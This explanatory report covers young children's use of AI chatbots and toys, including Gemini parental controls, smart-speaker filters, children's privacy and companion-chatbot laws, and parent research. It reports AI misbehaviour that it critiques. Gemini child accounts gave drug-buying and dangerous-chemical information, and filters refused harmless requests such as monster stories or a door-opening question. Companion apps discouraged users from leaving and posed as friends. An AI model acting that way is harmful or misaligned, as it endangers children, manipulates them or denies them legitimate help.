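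*Connected but at Risk* describes large analyses in which digital technology use accounts for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That average link is small, but it conflicts less with the Melbourne result than it seems to. Accounting for 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of all teenagers were heavy users, half were light users, and a quarter overall had high depressive symptoms, a correlation of that size would mean that about 27.6% of heavy users had high symptoms, compared with 22.4% of light users.

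Five extra teenagers in every 100 would be a serious matter for a country if social media were the cause, but the figure would barely help a parent predict how one particular teenager will feel. Much of the public argument is about whether such a number is large or small, but it is harder to find out what causes it.

Most studies haven't measured use in enough detail to help. Sursely, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Time Out*, found 217 studies of social media and adolescent mental health, of which 133 measured use only by time. Those studies count an hour of messages from a cousin the same as an hour of bullying. Punukollu, Unnam and Unnam (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health Outcomes in Secondary School Students*, point to emerging evidence that the kind of use matters more than the amount.

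### From teenagers to a six-year-old

Very little of this research includes young children. Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, combined 59 studies of nearly 550,000 people, all of them aged 12 or over.

Age is only part of the problem. Most of the suspected harms of social media come through other young people. A teenager compares herself with classmates, waits for their approval, sees pictures of a party she wasn't invited to, or is bullied in front of her whole year. A six-year-old talking to a smart speaker has no audience and isn't using it to talk to her friends. The argument about everyone's friendships moving online would apply to her only if her friends also started preferring their toys to each other.

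A young child with a talking toy faces different risks. She may believe a false answer about the Moon, or tell the toy something her father needed to hear. Studies of teenagers on Instagram can't show how likely either is, whichever side is right about Instagram. Parents deciding about a talking toy therefore have no reason to take comfort from the 0.4% figure or alarm from the Melbourne one.

The mistakes in this research carry over to AI more than its results do. Mansfield and colleagues think that how often or how long people say they use a product would be an even worse measure for AI than it was for social media. A parent who reports "half an hour a day" could be describing spelling help or a child whispering to a toy at bedtime. Mansfield's team wants researchers to record what young people do, get data from companies and, where it is ethical, assign children at random to different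 versions of a product. Xu's comparison of three versions of Elinor did this on a small scale, and it gave a clearer answer about learning than most of the 217 studies could have given about mental health.

### An answer nobody else has seen

Adults can watch a television episode before it airs, and every child then sees the same one. A video in a feed may reach a child without that check, but it still exists afterwards, so her parents can find it, other viewers can report it, and researchers can show it to other children.

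A chatbot composes its answer for one child when she asks, so no editor or teacher has read it beforehand. The answer may depend on her wording and on what the program has stored about her. Because the software usually picks its words with some randomness, her brother could ask the same question and hear a different answer. If nobody else is in the room and the device keeps no log, there may be no record of what she heard.

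Like a conversational AI, a grandfather gives a child private, personal answers that nobody reviews, and he may explain the Moon differently from one day to the next. But he knows the child, he can see when he has upset her, and his mistakes reach only his own family. One company's model may be answering a great many children at the same time.

This makes products hard to check. Suppose an AI toy gives a harmful reply once in every 1,000 answers. A parent who tries 50 questions before giving it to a child has only about a 5% chance of hearing one. If 100,000 children each ask the toy ten questions a day, about 1,000 of them will hear a harmful reply every day. De Freitas and colleagues needed 200 goodbyes per app to estimate how often each app discouraged people from leaving, and they tested only that situation.

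Personal answers are harder to review, but they could also make a chatbot a better teacher than a recording. Unlike a television programme, a chatbot can slow down for a child who doesn't know what a reptile is, if it detects that she doesn't know.

### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

Results from a long study would come too late for today's children. If researchers followed six-year-olds from now until they turned twelve, the results would arrive in the early 2030s and describe toys that were probably no longer sold. Companies will also find it easier to change a product now than after millions of families have grown used to it.

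The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group reasoned this way, following the precautionary principle, which supports action under uncertainty when there is good reason to expect it will reduce harm. The group also required any measure to be proportionate and unlikely to do harm itself. It recommended that parents not let young children use AI tools, toys or chatbots, even those made for them, "until the present state of knowledge improves". The advice concerns under-fives, and most of the evidence behind the wider report is about total screen time.

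Past alarms are a reason to be wary of overreacting. Mansfield and colleagues place social media in a long line of panics, including those over radio dramas, comics and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. They also give examples of restrictions that went further than the evidence supported. The American Academy of Pediatrics once advised no screens for children under two and at most two hours a day for older ones, then rewrote the advice in 2016 after a review found too little support for specific limits. For ten years, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online games between midnight and six in the morning, and research suggested that the law had no effect.

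Earlier exaggeration doesn't prove that present worries are wrong. Unlike comics, conversational AI can reply to a child and remember the child's name. Even Mansfield and colleagues see clear reasons not to treat technology as a replacement for human contact in young children's development. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of their paper, they call for active steps now so that AI can be safe and beneficial for children.

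A rule should require stronger evidence when children would lose more if the fear behind it turned out to be wrong. A child would lose almost nothing if a toy could no longer say that it will be lonely when she leaves, because nobody has suggested that she learns anything from hearing this. Keeping every conversational program away from six-year-olds could take away much more. Some would lose a reading partner like the ones that helped children in Xu's experiments, and the loss would be greatest for children whose parents have little time to read with them or struggle with the language of their books.

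## Supervised AI accounts and the law

Since 2025, Google has let children under 13 use its chatbot, Gemini, through accounts that their parents control. Parents decide whether a child can use Gemini, but Google doesn't show them the child's questions or Gemini's answers. America's children's privacy law limits what companies may do with a child's data, and newer laws limit how far chatbots can pose as friends, but none of these laws requires chatbots to answer children's questions correctly.

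### Turning Gemini on

Parents supervise a child's Google account through an app called Family Link. Google says the app lets them block apps, see which ones a child uses and for how long, set a daily limit on screen time and lock a device at bedtime. According to Google's help page, a parent must turn on Gemini separately before a child under 13 can use it, and can turn it off at any time. Google emails the parent when the child first uses it. Gemini isn't available for supervised accounts in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

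The terms were looser at launch. Li (2025), in *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link*, published the email in which Google told parents that April that their children would soon have access, that they could disable it, and that Google would let them know when a child first used it. A parent who never opened the email therefore agreed by default. Google had reversed this by May 2026, and children now don't get Gemini unless a parent acts.

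Google warns parents on its help page that Gemini can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual", and that its replies can seem overly encouraging. It advises them to explore Gemini with their child, show the child how to double-check answers, and explain that Gemini isn't a friend or somebody to tell secrets to.

That is reasonable advice for a ten-year-old, but a six-year-old who asks why the sky is blue, one of Google's own examples of a child's question, can't look it up elsewhere if she can't read. Her parents also see the warning when they set up the account, possibly months before she gets a wrong answer, and they may be in another room when she does.

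*Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) describes an assistant that Google introduced for parents in December 2026. It runs on Gemini and lets parents change settings or get guidance by asking, which should help those who have trouble finding the right menu.

### What Google keeps and what parents can't see

Adults who use Gemini have a setting called Keep Activity, which saves their chats in a history and lets Google use them to train its AI. Google doesn't offer this setting to children under 13. According to the August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when the setting is off for any user, Google keeps their chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback, though its reviewers may still read some for safety reasons.

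If children's chats follow the same terms, Google deletes each conversation within 72 hours, and it never appears in the account's history. The same setting keeps the child's questions out of Google's training data. This protects the child's privacy, but a parent who later hears that Gemini said something odd about the Moon can't look up the conversation.

Google's help page invites families to report bad answers, and a child can do so herself by marking a reply as a bad response. Under the general privacy terms, anyone who sends feedback also sends up to 24 hours of recent chats. Trained staff can read these chats, and Google can keep them, detached from the account, for up to three years. The terms don't mention an exception for children. A six-year-old who marks a joke as bad because she didn't find it funny might also send everything she had told Gemini that day.

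Google may be planning to tell parents more by alerting them if Gemini detects that a child is discussing self-harm. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unfinished messages in the code of Google's Android app, including one telling the child about these alerts. Google had not released the feature, and companies sometimes drop such plans. Schenck worries that the message might stop teenagers from mentioning their troubles. For a six-year-old, the bigger limitation is that the alerts would not cover ordinary sadness or false answers from Gemini.

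### Filters and reading level

Google adds extra filters for minors that are meant to block unsuitable content and to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions, or playing a harmful character. It repeatedly tells parents that the filters are "not perfect".

Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13*, an outside assessment, found that one of these protections works well. Gemini clearly told children that it was a computer and not a friend, as the Cambridge researchers wanted Gabbo to do. The content filters were much less consistent. Gemini refused to say where to get caffeine or to write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it gave child accounts specific instructions for obtaining LSD and other illegal drugs. It also gave information about dangerous household chemicals and medicines, even after a user had talked about self-harm in the same chat.

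Many six-year-olds want monster stories and they rarely ask where to buy LSD, so at this age the filters may annoy children by refusing harmless requests more often than they let through something shocking. The answers about chemicals are still a real danger in a house where children can reach the chemicals. Common Sense Media's testers showed what Gemini could produce without being tricked, but they didn't measure how often children come across it.

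The testers also found that Gemini's answers, including those to ordinary questions, had an average reading level between the American tenth and eleventh grades, when pupils are about 16. Only one in four fell below the eighth grade. Hearing such an answer aloud would not make it much easier for a six-year-old. Google knows a child's age from the account, but Gemini gave five-year-olds and twelve-year-olds the same responses. A child could ask for simpler words, but Gemini went back to complicated ones in the next chat. The assessment is undated, and newer versions may do better.

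Common Sense Media advises that children under 5 not use chatbots and that those aged 6 to 12 use them only with close supervision, but this advice does not cover five-year-olds.

### Blocking, limiting, filtering and showing

Parental controls can block a program, limit the time a child spends on it, filter what it produces, or show parents what happened. Each would deal differently with the imaginary AI toy that told a six-year-old that the Earth's shadow causes a half Moon.

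Blocking the chatbot would have prevented the false answer about the Moon, but also every correct answer. It is the main control parents have over Gemini. *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Google's approach as "all or nothing" and reports finding code for daily Gemini limits that Google had not yet released. A time limit can keep a child from talking to a chatbot for an hour after bedtime, but it can't do much to prevent a false answer when the question and answer take only 20 seconds.

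Filters screen for unsuitable subjects such as sex, violence or drugs, so they let through a false statement about the Moon. To catch it, the software would have to detect that it was false, and a model that could do this reliably wouldn't have made the mistake.

Only the fourth kind of control gives a parent the chance to notice the error, and products differ most on this.

| Product | Whom the account or toy is for | What a parent can see |
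|---|---|---|
| Gemini, supervised account | Under-13s, once a parent turns it on | Time spent and a notice of first use, but no chats |
| ChatGPT, linked account (as launched in September 2025) | Ages 13 to 17 | No chats, but an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress |
| Alexa with Amazon's children's settings | Children, with a parent's permission | Recordings of what the child said |
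| Gabbo | Young children | A written log of conversations |

The two products that show parents the most are voice devices, which six-year-olds are more likely to use. Logs also have limits. Gabbo's log may repeat the toy's mishearings, and a child who asks ten questions a day produces about 300 exchanges a month, more than most parents will read. A parent who also believes the shadow explanation would see nothing wrong with the answer.

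OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, so a six-year-old can only use it on somebody else's account. The controls for teenagers don't apply there, because the software treats her as the adult who signed in.

### Shared speakers and parents' phones

Most of these controls are tied to an account, and a young child often uses a device without an account of her own. She can bypass the controls without trying to, by picking up her mother's phone or talking to the speaker in the kitchen.

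Google's home speakers use a feature called Voice Match to try to recognise who is speaking. To set it up, a child repeats a few phrases aloud. If the child can't read them yet, Google suggests that a parent whisper each one in the child's ear, away from the microphone, so that the speaker doesn't learn the parent's voice instead. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* explains that the child then always gets filtered answers. What everyone else hears depends on a setting for the whole home.

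| Setting | Child with Voice Match | Visiting child | Adult with Voice Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all responses | Filtered | Unfiltered | Unfiltered |
| Filter responses for guests | Filtered | Filtered | Unfiltered |
| Filter responses for everyone | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |

Under the first setting, a visiting six-year-old hears the same answers as an adult, and so does a child who lives there if nobody has set up her voice. Children can also unlink their own voices, and Google warns that removing Voice Match may give a child access to content the device would otherwise restrict.

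Parents can also give a child access to a chatbot by upgrading a smart speaker, without realizing they have done so. Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Adds Spanish Support and Launches in Mexico* reports that Google opened Gemini on its speakers to supervised children's accounts. Google tells parents on its help page that if they have upgraded a speaker to Gemini, their child now has access to it. A mother who has never turned on the Gemini app for her son might still give him access to Gemini by upgrading the kitchen speaker for her own convenience.

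The older Google Assistant had a stricter option that let parents limit it to basic requests, such as the weather and sums, and family-friendly material, such as definitions from a children's dictionary. According to the launch email, parents' Assistant settings don't carry over to Gemini.

### Search at home and at school

Children can still use Google's AI through Google Search after Gemini is turned off. Neither parents nor schools can turn off the Search version, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* by Torney, who works on AI assessments for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. A supervised account has SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, but Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* warns that a child who searches without signing in, or on a parent's account, gets the same responses as an adult.

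The institute rated these search features an "unacceptable risk", partly because they missed signs of suicidal thinking. Google told Axios that the testers had used "ambiguous and contrived queries", according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. eWeek adds that the tests didn't measure how often children meet harmful answers. Both are fair points about how serious the risk is, but neither affects the complaint that parents can't turn the features off. The test accounts were for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, so the ratings provide little evidence about how the features would handle a six-year-old's questions.

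Schools now face the same problem. In August 2026 Google opened Gemini in Classroom, its software for assignments, to pupils of all ages, and switched it on by default at schools that already allowed Gemini. After criticism, Google announced in November that it would turn off Gemini and Search on school accounts until administrators turned them on. eNCA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reports that Google had set no date for the change, and that schools would not be able to offer Search without its AI features. Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, explained that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated".

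Google says this gives schools more choice. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using its monopoly power to force AI into schools. A teacher of six-year-olds can give up search fairly easily, because most of the class couldn't read the results. A school with pupils of all ages would lose much more. Google could ease the problem by offering a version of search that only returns links, as search engines did for decades.

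### An advertisement for an "AI friend"

Chelsea Redeker, a mother of two in Virginia, had set up her children's iPads with child accounts, a limit of about 30 minutes, and a requirement that she approve every app download. Her Newsweek essay, *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026), describes what happened when her daughter, then about seven, was playing a free game about rolling marbles.

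While playing a game on an iPad, a girl saw an app advertised as a friend for her. When she tapped "download", the iPad sent a request to the phone of her mother, Redeker, a stay-at-home mother who was always around. The girl then came upstairs to ask for the app, saying, "Mom, I can talk to it about my day when you're not around."

Redeker refused and explained that the "friend" was a computer pretending to have feelings. Her daughter thought this unfair, because it looked fun and it was a friend. Redeker then put both iPads in a closet. The children had tantrums for about a week and then stopped asking. The family now uses the tablets only on long journeys, with films she has downloaded.

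The approval request kept the app off the iPad and led to a conversation the two might not otherwise have had, but Redeker's daughter still wanted the app. The request only covered downloads. Redeker had approved the marble game but couldn't screen the advertisements inside it, and one of those had already persuaded her daughter that she needed somebody to talk to.

This is one mother's recollection of events about two years earlier, and Redeker now runs an online platform that advises parents about technology. The girl never used the app, so the story can't show how it would have affected her. But the advertisement was shorter than a television commercial, which suggests how little persuasion a seven-year-old may need, even with a parent upstairs.

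### What COPPA covers

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know a user is under 13. Before such a service collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, it must tell the parents directly and get "verifiable parental consent". A company might ask for a signed form, a card payment or an identity document, because a child could easily tick a box on a parent's behalf.

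Under COPPA, a company must ask for a parent's consent again if it makes a material change to how it collects or uses a child's data. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and Fairplay, which advocates on children's media, relied on this rule in *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025). They told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, that Google's opt-out launch of Gemini appeared to break the law.

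The groups' case depends on whether a chatbot is a material change from the services that parents had already accepted. Google could reply that these children were already typing questions into its search box. I think the groups have the stronger argument, and that most parents would agree, because a child is likely to tell a chatbot much more than she would type into a search box, and because Google itself warned parents about personal information. Whatever the legal answer, Google later required parents to turn Gemini on, which removed the main objection for new users.

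The FTC's revised rule, published in April 2025, requires fuller notices and a separate consent before a company shares a child's data with others, as a letter from the Center for Digital Democracy notes. Under the rule's exception for voice, a service can take a child's spoken request without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond, and deletes it immediately. A simple smart speaker that worked this way could answer a six-year-old's questions without her parents' permission.

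COPPA governs data because Congress wrote it in the early years of the web, when people worried that websites were collecting children's names and addresses for marketing. The best-known case about a voice assistant also concerned data, not whether the assistant's answers were true. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and had not properly honoured parents' requests to delete data.

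An AI toy could therefore give children a false answer about the Moon without breaking COPPA, provided that their parents had consented and the company protected their data, but it would break the law if it secretly kept recordings, even if all its answers were correct. COPPA would also have done little about the marble game. It restricts the use of a child's data to choose which advertisements she sees, but a company can show every player the same advertisement without knowing anything about them.

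### Laws on companions, toys and social media

Lawmakers have since begun to regulate the chatbots themselves, mostly because of teenagers who became attached to them or talked to them about suicide. In October 2026 New York passed a law against unsafe chatbot features for under-18s, including pretending to be human and building emotional dependency. Redeker reports that from 2027 a chatbot there won't be allowed to suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child.

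Under this law, a talking toy could still explain the Moon to a six-year-old, but it couldn't claim to love her. She might then be less likely to believe it just because she thinks it loves her. As Redeker describes it, the law governs how a chatbot behaves, so it isn't clear whether it would cover an advertisement that appears in a marble game and promises a friend.

California had acted a year earlier with a law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. A child who asks only a few questions at a time will never hear that reminder. The law also excludes smart speakers that neither keep up a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. In January 2026 a state senator, Steve Padilla, proposed going further with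 a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots. The ban would affect young children far more than the reminder does, since it would take the toys out of the shops.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages. The bill was aimed at programs that simulate friendship or therapy. A chatbot that explains how fish breathe might fall outside the ban, but adults would still have to prove their age to use it.

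Britain and Australia regulate different parts of the problem:

| Rule | What it covers | What it does about a six-year-old's factual question |
|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | How online services and connected toys use children's data | Protects her data, like COPPA |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal and harmful material on search engines and on services where users share content | Covers dangerous answers in AI search, but not ordinary mistakes |
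| Australia's codes on age-restricted material | Sexual, violent and self-harm material, including from companion chatbots | Nothing, unless the answer strays into those subjects |
| Australia's social media age limit | Accounts for under-16s on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram | Nothing |

British ministers said in February 2026 that they would close a gap in the Online Safety Act by applying its rules on illegal content to all chatbots. The change wouldn't cover false statements about the Moon, because they aren't illegal.

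Australia's age limit is the most publicized of these rules but the least relevant to young children's questions. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The limit applies to services whose main purpose includes letting people interact with each other, and a child talking only to a chatbot isn't interacting with other people.

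Lawmakers have good reasons not to require correct answers. Somebody would have to decide what counts as correct, and a company facing a fine for every mistake might refuse to answer children at all. A regulator could instead require companies to test children's products on the questions young children really ask, and to publish how often the answers are wrong and how often a six-year-old can understand them. Parents would then at least know how much checking a product needs.

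### Companies, parents and privacy

EPIC and Fairplay argue that Google "unfairly shifts all responsibility onto parents". They say companies should have to show that these products are safe and suitable for children, because companies profit from the products and understand them best. They also say that expecting young children to double-check an AI is developmentally inappropriate.

The strongest support for placing a duty on companies is that even careful parents can't control some things. A father can't make Gemini remember that his daughter is six, remove the AI from search, or see which advertisements a game will show. Only the company can change these. He would still have a role, because he can do things that Google can't, such as noticing that an answer has frightened her. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* tells parents that a child's account gives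 access to services that have "not been designed or tailored for children", including generative AI. This is honest, but warning parents doesn't replace designing the service for the children who use it.

Protecting children can conflict with privacy, because a company must know who is a child. A service that checks age by scanning faces, for example, has to scan every user, including the children. In February 2026 the FTC issued a statement encouraging services to adopt age checks. Privacy groups replied that the statement "sets a weak federal floor" for how companies handle the data, as EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026) reports. They also objected that it sidesteps COPPA's requirement for parental consent, according to Biometric Update's *FTC can do better on age assurance, say privacy rights' groups*.

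This conflict is often avoidable for a six-year-old. Her supervised account already contains her age, so Google doesn't need to collect anything more to give her simpler answers. On a shared speaker, Voice Match requires a stored model of her voice, but filtering responses for everyone requires no voice model and also protects her visiting friends. The drawback is that the adults in the house get more cautious answers too.

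Letting parents read the conversation raises a similar problem. A six-year-old has a much weaker claim to privacy from her parents than a teenager does, but somebody has to store a log before a parent can read it. A company could send each conversation to the parent's phone and then delete its own copy. Parents could then check the conversations without the company building up a record of the child's questions.

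Critics of strict rules worry most about what children would lose. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher chatbot bill in October 2025, he said it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Banning accounts for young children can also lead them to use AI with fewer protections. In Britain, a six-year-old can't have a supervised Gemini account with filters for minors, but she can still ask Gemini a question on her father's phone, and it will answer as if he had asked.

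## What parents can do

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American parents what they would change in made-up exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Most wanted the chatbot to find out why the child was asking, explain risks, and refer serious matters to an adult. A parent sitting next to a six-year-old can already do all of this. Experiments support some of the usual advice on how to do it, but no one has tested the advice as a whole.

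### What worried the parents

The researchers used a small OpenAI model to write both the child's and the chatbot's side of 160 exchanges. They cut these to 66 and asked four other parents how realistic and how worrying each one was. They kept 12 that seemed realistic and on which the four disagreed. The 24 parents then discussed as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes. Their children were aged 6 to 18, and only four of the 24 had a child aged 6 to 8.

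| What worried parents | Parents who raised it (of 24) |
|---|---|
| The child might mean harm | 20 |
| The reply missed what the child meant or why she asked | 13 |
| The reply took too little account of a risk | 9 |
| The reply was too complicated | 7 |
| The reply could upset the child | 7 |
| The reply gave the child a dangerous idea | 5 |
| The child might come to depend on the chatbot | 5 |

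In one exchange, a child asks for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot refuses, citing safety and the law. One parent objected that there was "more than one way to look at it". The child may be locked out of her own house, and a parent would first ask which door she meant. In another exchange, the chatbot uses the word "asphyxiation" when explaining what can happen if someone leaves the stove on. Parents saw such language as a safety problem, because a child can't follow a warning she doesn't understand.

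Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to ask what the child meant, and the same number wanted it to explain what was wrong with a request. Ten wanted it to tell the child to ask her family for guidance, and nine wanted replies that suited her age. Only three wanted it to remind the child that it isn't human, although such reminders are often a top recommendation in professional advice.

Driscoll and colleagues also asked how parents wanted to hear about such conversations. Twenty wanted an alert when something worrying came up and 13 wanted full transcripts, but only one asked to be present while the child used the chatbot. Most of these parents had older children, who would probably not want a parent sitting beside them. With a six-year-old, relying on alerts would be a mistake, because alerts, like filters, would probably miss false answers. The 12 exchanges were mostly about things like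 fires, hacking and insults, and none of the worries that the researchers list is about a false answer.

### Limits, company and conversation

"Parental mediation" is researchers' term for what parents do about their children's media use. Parents can set limits, use the medium with their children, or talk with them about it. Studies of internet use often add monitoring, which means checking afterwards what the children did.

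*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025) cites research in which parental control apps reduced children's exposure to unsuitable material, and other research in which too much monitoring strained family relationships. Driscoll and colleagues cite evidence that children whose parents rely too heavily on restrictions may not learn to control their own use. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025) describes all the traditional strategies as having limited effectiveness online. It mentions a study of children's reviews of parental control apps, 76% of which gave one star out of five. Children who like these apps are probably underrepresented in the reviews, and six-year-olds are not represented at all.

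None of the three papers gives the size of these effects, and much of the research behind them concerns teenagers. Surveys of parents' rules are also hard to interpret because parents often tighten rules after something goes wrong. Strict homes can therefore seem to have more trouble even if the rules are helping.

Limits on chatbot use are easier to enforce when a child is six than when she is fourteen, because the parents own the devices and a six-year-old can't easily get round the limits. She also loses little by not having a chatbot in her bedroom.

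The clearest figures on shared use come from reading. In Ying Xu's picture-book experiment, children who were asked questions during the story scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who only listened. A parent who sits beside a child but looks at his own phone is therefore unlikely to help her learn much, though he would hear what the AI told her.

On conversation, Driscoll and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most successful approaches teach children to notice and manage their own behaviour. This is a sensible aim at any age, but five-year-olds still need an adult to tell them when it's bedtime, so parents can't expect much self-management from them.

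### A parent in the room with a chatbot

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a trial of shared chatbot use at this age. Children aged 5 and 6 each made up one story with the animated red panda Fluffo, one with a parent, and a last one with both. The children wore a cap that used near-infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain, and 18 of them produced usable recordings.

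Kim and colleagues measured activity in a brain region that people use to think about what someone else has in mind. Children who credited Fluffo with more ability to see and hear had more activity there when they were alone with Fluffo, and less when a parent joined in. In an exploratory analysis, children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also rated themselves as more scared at the end. The researchers suggest that a parent may help some children make sense of a strange new partner and stay calm.

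That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The session with both partners always came last, when the children had already got used to Fluffo. They rated their mood only after that session, so their fear can't be traced to their time alone with the chatbot. A researcher also approved every reply before Fluffo spoke it, so the study couldn't test whether a parent's presence makes a child less likely to believe something false.

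### Teaching a young child about AI

AI literacy includes knowing what AI can and can't do. According to Zero to Three, an American early childhood organisation, there is evidence that children can begin to learn this at four or five, but parents needn't hurry. In UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age*, Xu similarly suggests starting young and following the child's curiosity, for example when the child notices a device at home or asks how it works.

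Today's Parent describes two games for young children. In one, the child sorts things by whether they need food, can feel sad or can only pretend to talk. In the other, she guesses the next word of a sentence, and her parent shows her whether the phone's autocomplete picks the same word.

The sorting game may help a child see that a smart speaker isn't alive, but nearly all the children asked about the "SmartBot" already knew that, and knowing it doesn't stop a child from believing what she hears. The guessing game is more relevant to overtrust because it shows her that a machine can produce a likely word without checking whether the sentence is true. If she says "The cat sat on the..." and the phone suggests "mat", a parent can point out that the phone has never seen the cat.

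Gallagher's *Raising Thoughtful Kids in an AI World* (2026) summarises a review of 30 studies with children aged 5 to 18. The review concluded that children should learn to "question, critique, and transform" AI and to ask who benefits from it. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) also recommends talking about how and why companies design these products. A six-year-old might understand a small part of this, such as that the people who made a talking toy would like her to want another one.

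In Australia, the ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (2026) announced a pilot project with children on the tendency of some AI systems to "always agree" with the user. This is a good subject for young children because they know from their own friendships that a friend who agrees with everything isn't much help. But there seems to be no published trial showing that such teaching makes children aged five to seven better at rejecting a false answer.

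Just telling a child that AI makes mistakes may not change much. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden. Thirty-five six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each got 21 questions. For each question, the child chose between their own mother or father, who was on the phone in a nearby room, and ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. Only the one they chose would answer. Experiments in which children this young choose between a person and a working chatbot are rare. The averages below are calculated from the scores in the SmarterArticles account.

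| Type of question | Went to ChatGPT, age 6 (of 7) | Went to ChatGPT, age 8 (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as how far away the Moon is | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people, such as why someone keeps looking at you | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life, such as her first word | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Of the children, 82% said that the AI could make mistakes. The share was 94% among eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% among six-year-olds. Most of the children therefore already knew what parents are supposed to warn them about, and still preferred to ask ChatGPT how far away the Moon is. This was reasonable, since ChatGPT would probably give a more accurate answer than their parents.

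The children's preference for ChatGPT on questions about other people is harder to defend. A mother may know that the boy who keeps looking at her daughter is new at school and shy, but ChatGPT lacks this information unless someone has provided it. The children had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand, so novelty may have made it more attractive. They also all came from one Swedish university city, and talking to a parent by phone is less inviting than talking in person.

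### "Do fish get thirsty?"

Suppose a six-year-old in bed asks her AI toy whether fish get thirsty. It replies that they don't, because they soak up all the water they need and never have to drink. This is roughly right for a river trout, which absorbs fresh water through its gills and skin, but wrong for a cod, which loses water to the salty sea and has to drink to replace it. A current chatbot would probably explain the difference, but this toy doesn't. The answer fits everything the girl knows about fish, so she accepts it and asks about sharks.

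Now suppose she asks her father at breakfast instead, with the toy on the table.

1. He asks what she thinks. She says that fish aren't thirsty because they can open their mouths and drink whenever they like.
2. They ask the toy together and listen. He points out that the toy disagrees with her, because it claims that fish never drink.
3. He asks how the toy could know, and whether it has ever met a fish. She says no. He tells her that it learned from a huge amount of writing and sometimes mixes things up.
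4. They look in a library book about the sea, which explains that many sea fish drink. She was right about the cod, and the toy was wrong.

They still don't know whether a cod feels thirsty as she does, and her father can tell her so.

His questions resemble those Scientific American suggests parents ask: what the child thinks, why she thinks so, and how they could find out. In a Michigan Public article for parents of teenagers (2025), Xu similarly recommends putting a child's question to a chatbot, discussing how it might have produced the answer, and checking other sources. No one has tested the full set of these steps with six-year-olds, but there is some evidence for most of them individually.

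| Step | Nearest evidence | Ages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She guesses first | Children learned more from a science programme when its main character asked them questions, even if her replies ignored their answers | 4–7 | A test with a chatbot |
| They listen together | Kim and colleagues' brain recordings with and without a parent | 5–6 | Any measure of what the child believes |
| He asks how the toy could know | None that tests the question itself | | A test at any age |
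| They check a book | Children who had heard obvious falsehoods checked about three times as many aliens before accepting a new claim | 4–6 | Evidence that the habit lasts |

The guess also gives the girl something to compare the toy's answer with. Because she has already said that fish drink, she can notice if the toy's answer is different and then use the book to check which is right.

Checking a chatbot's answer in a book is harder than tapping an alien on a screen. A book about fish may not mention thirst, or may be too difficult for the child. When it does cover the question, it will usually confirm the chatbot's answer. Checking is still worth doing now and then, because a child who finds that the answer was right learns something about the chatbot's accuracy as well as about fish.

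Writers at the Joan Ganz Cooney Center argue that letting children experiment with AI and see its faults teaches them to think critically and to persist when they aren't sure. The girl at breakfast gets some of this practice when the toy gives one wrong answer about cod. Her father shouldn't make a game of catching every mistake, though, because she may conclude that the toy is always wrong.

### What the experts advise

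Advisers disagree most about whether a five-year-old should use a chatbot at all. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) recommends no chatbot use at age five and under, and limited use alongside a parent from 6 to 12. It argues that younger children can't fully tell AI from real people, that they learn from small frustrations such as a hard puzzle, and that reading aloud is one of the best ways for parents to bond with them. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the organisation advises against any use of AI toys by children under 5 and advises "extreme caution" from 6 to 13, so neither recommendation covers five-year-olds.

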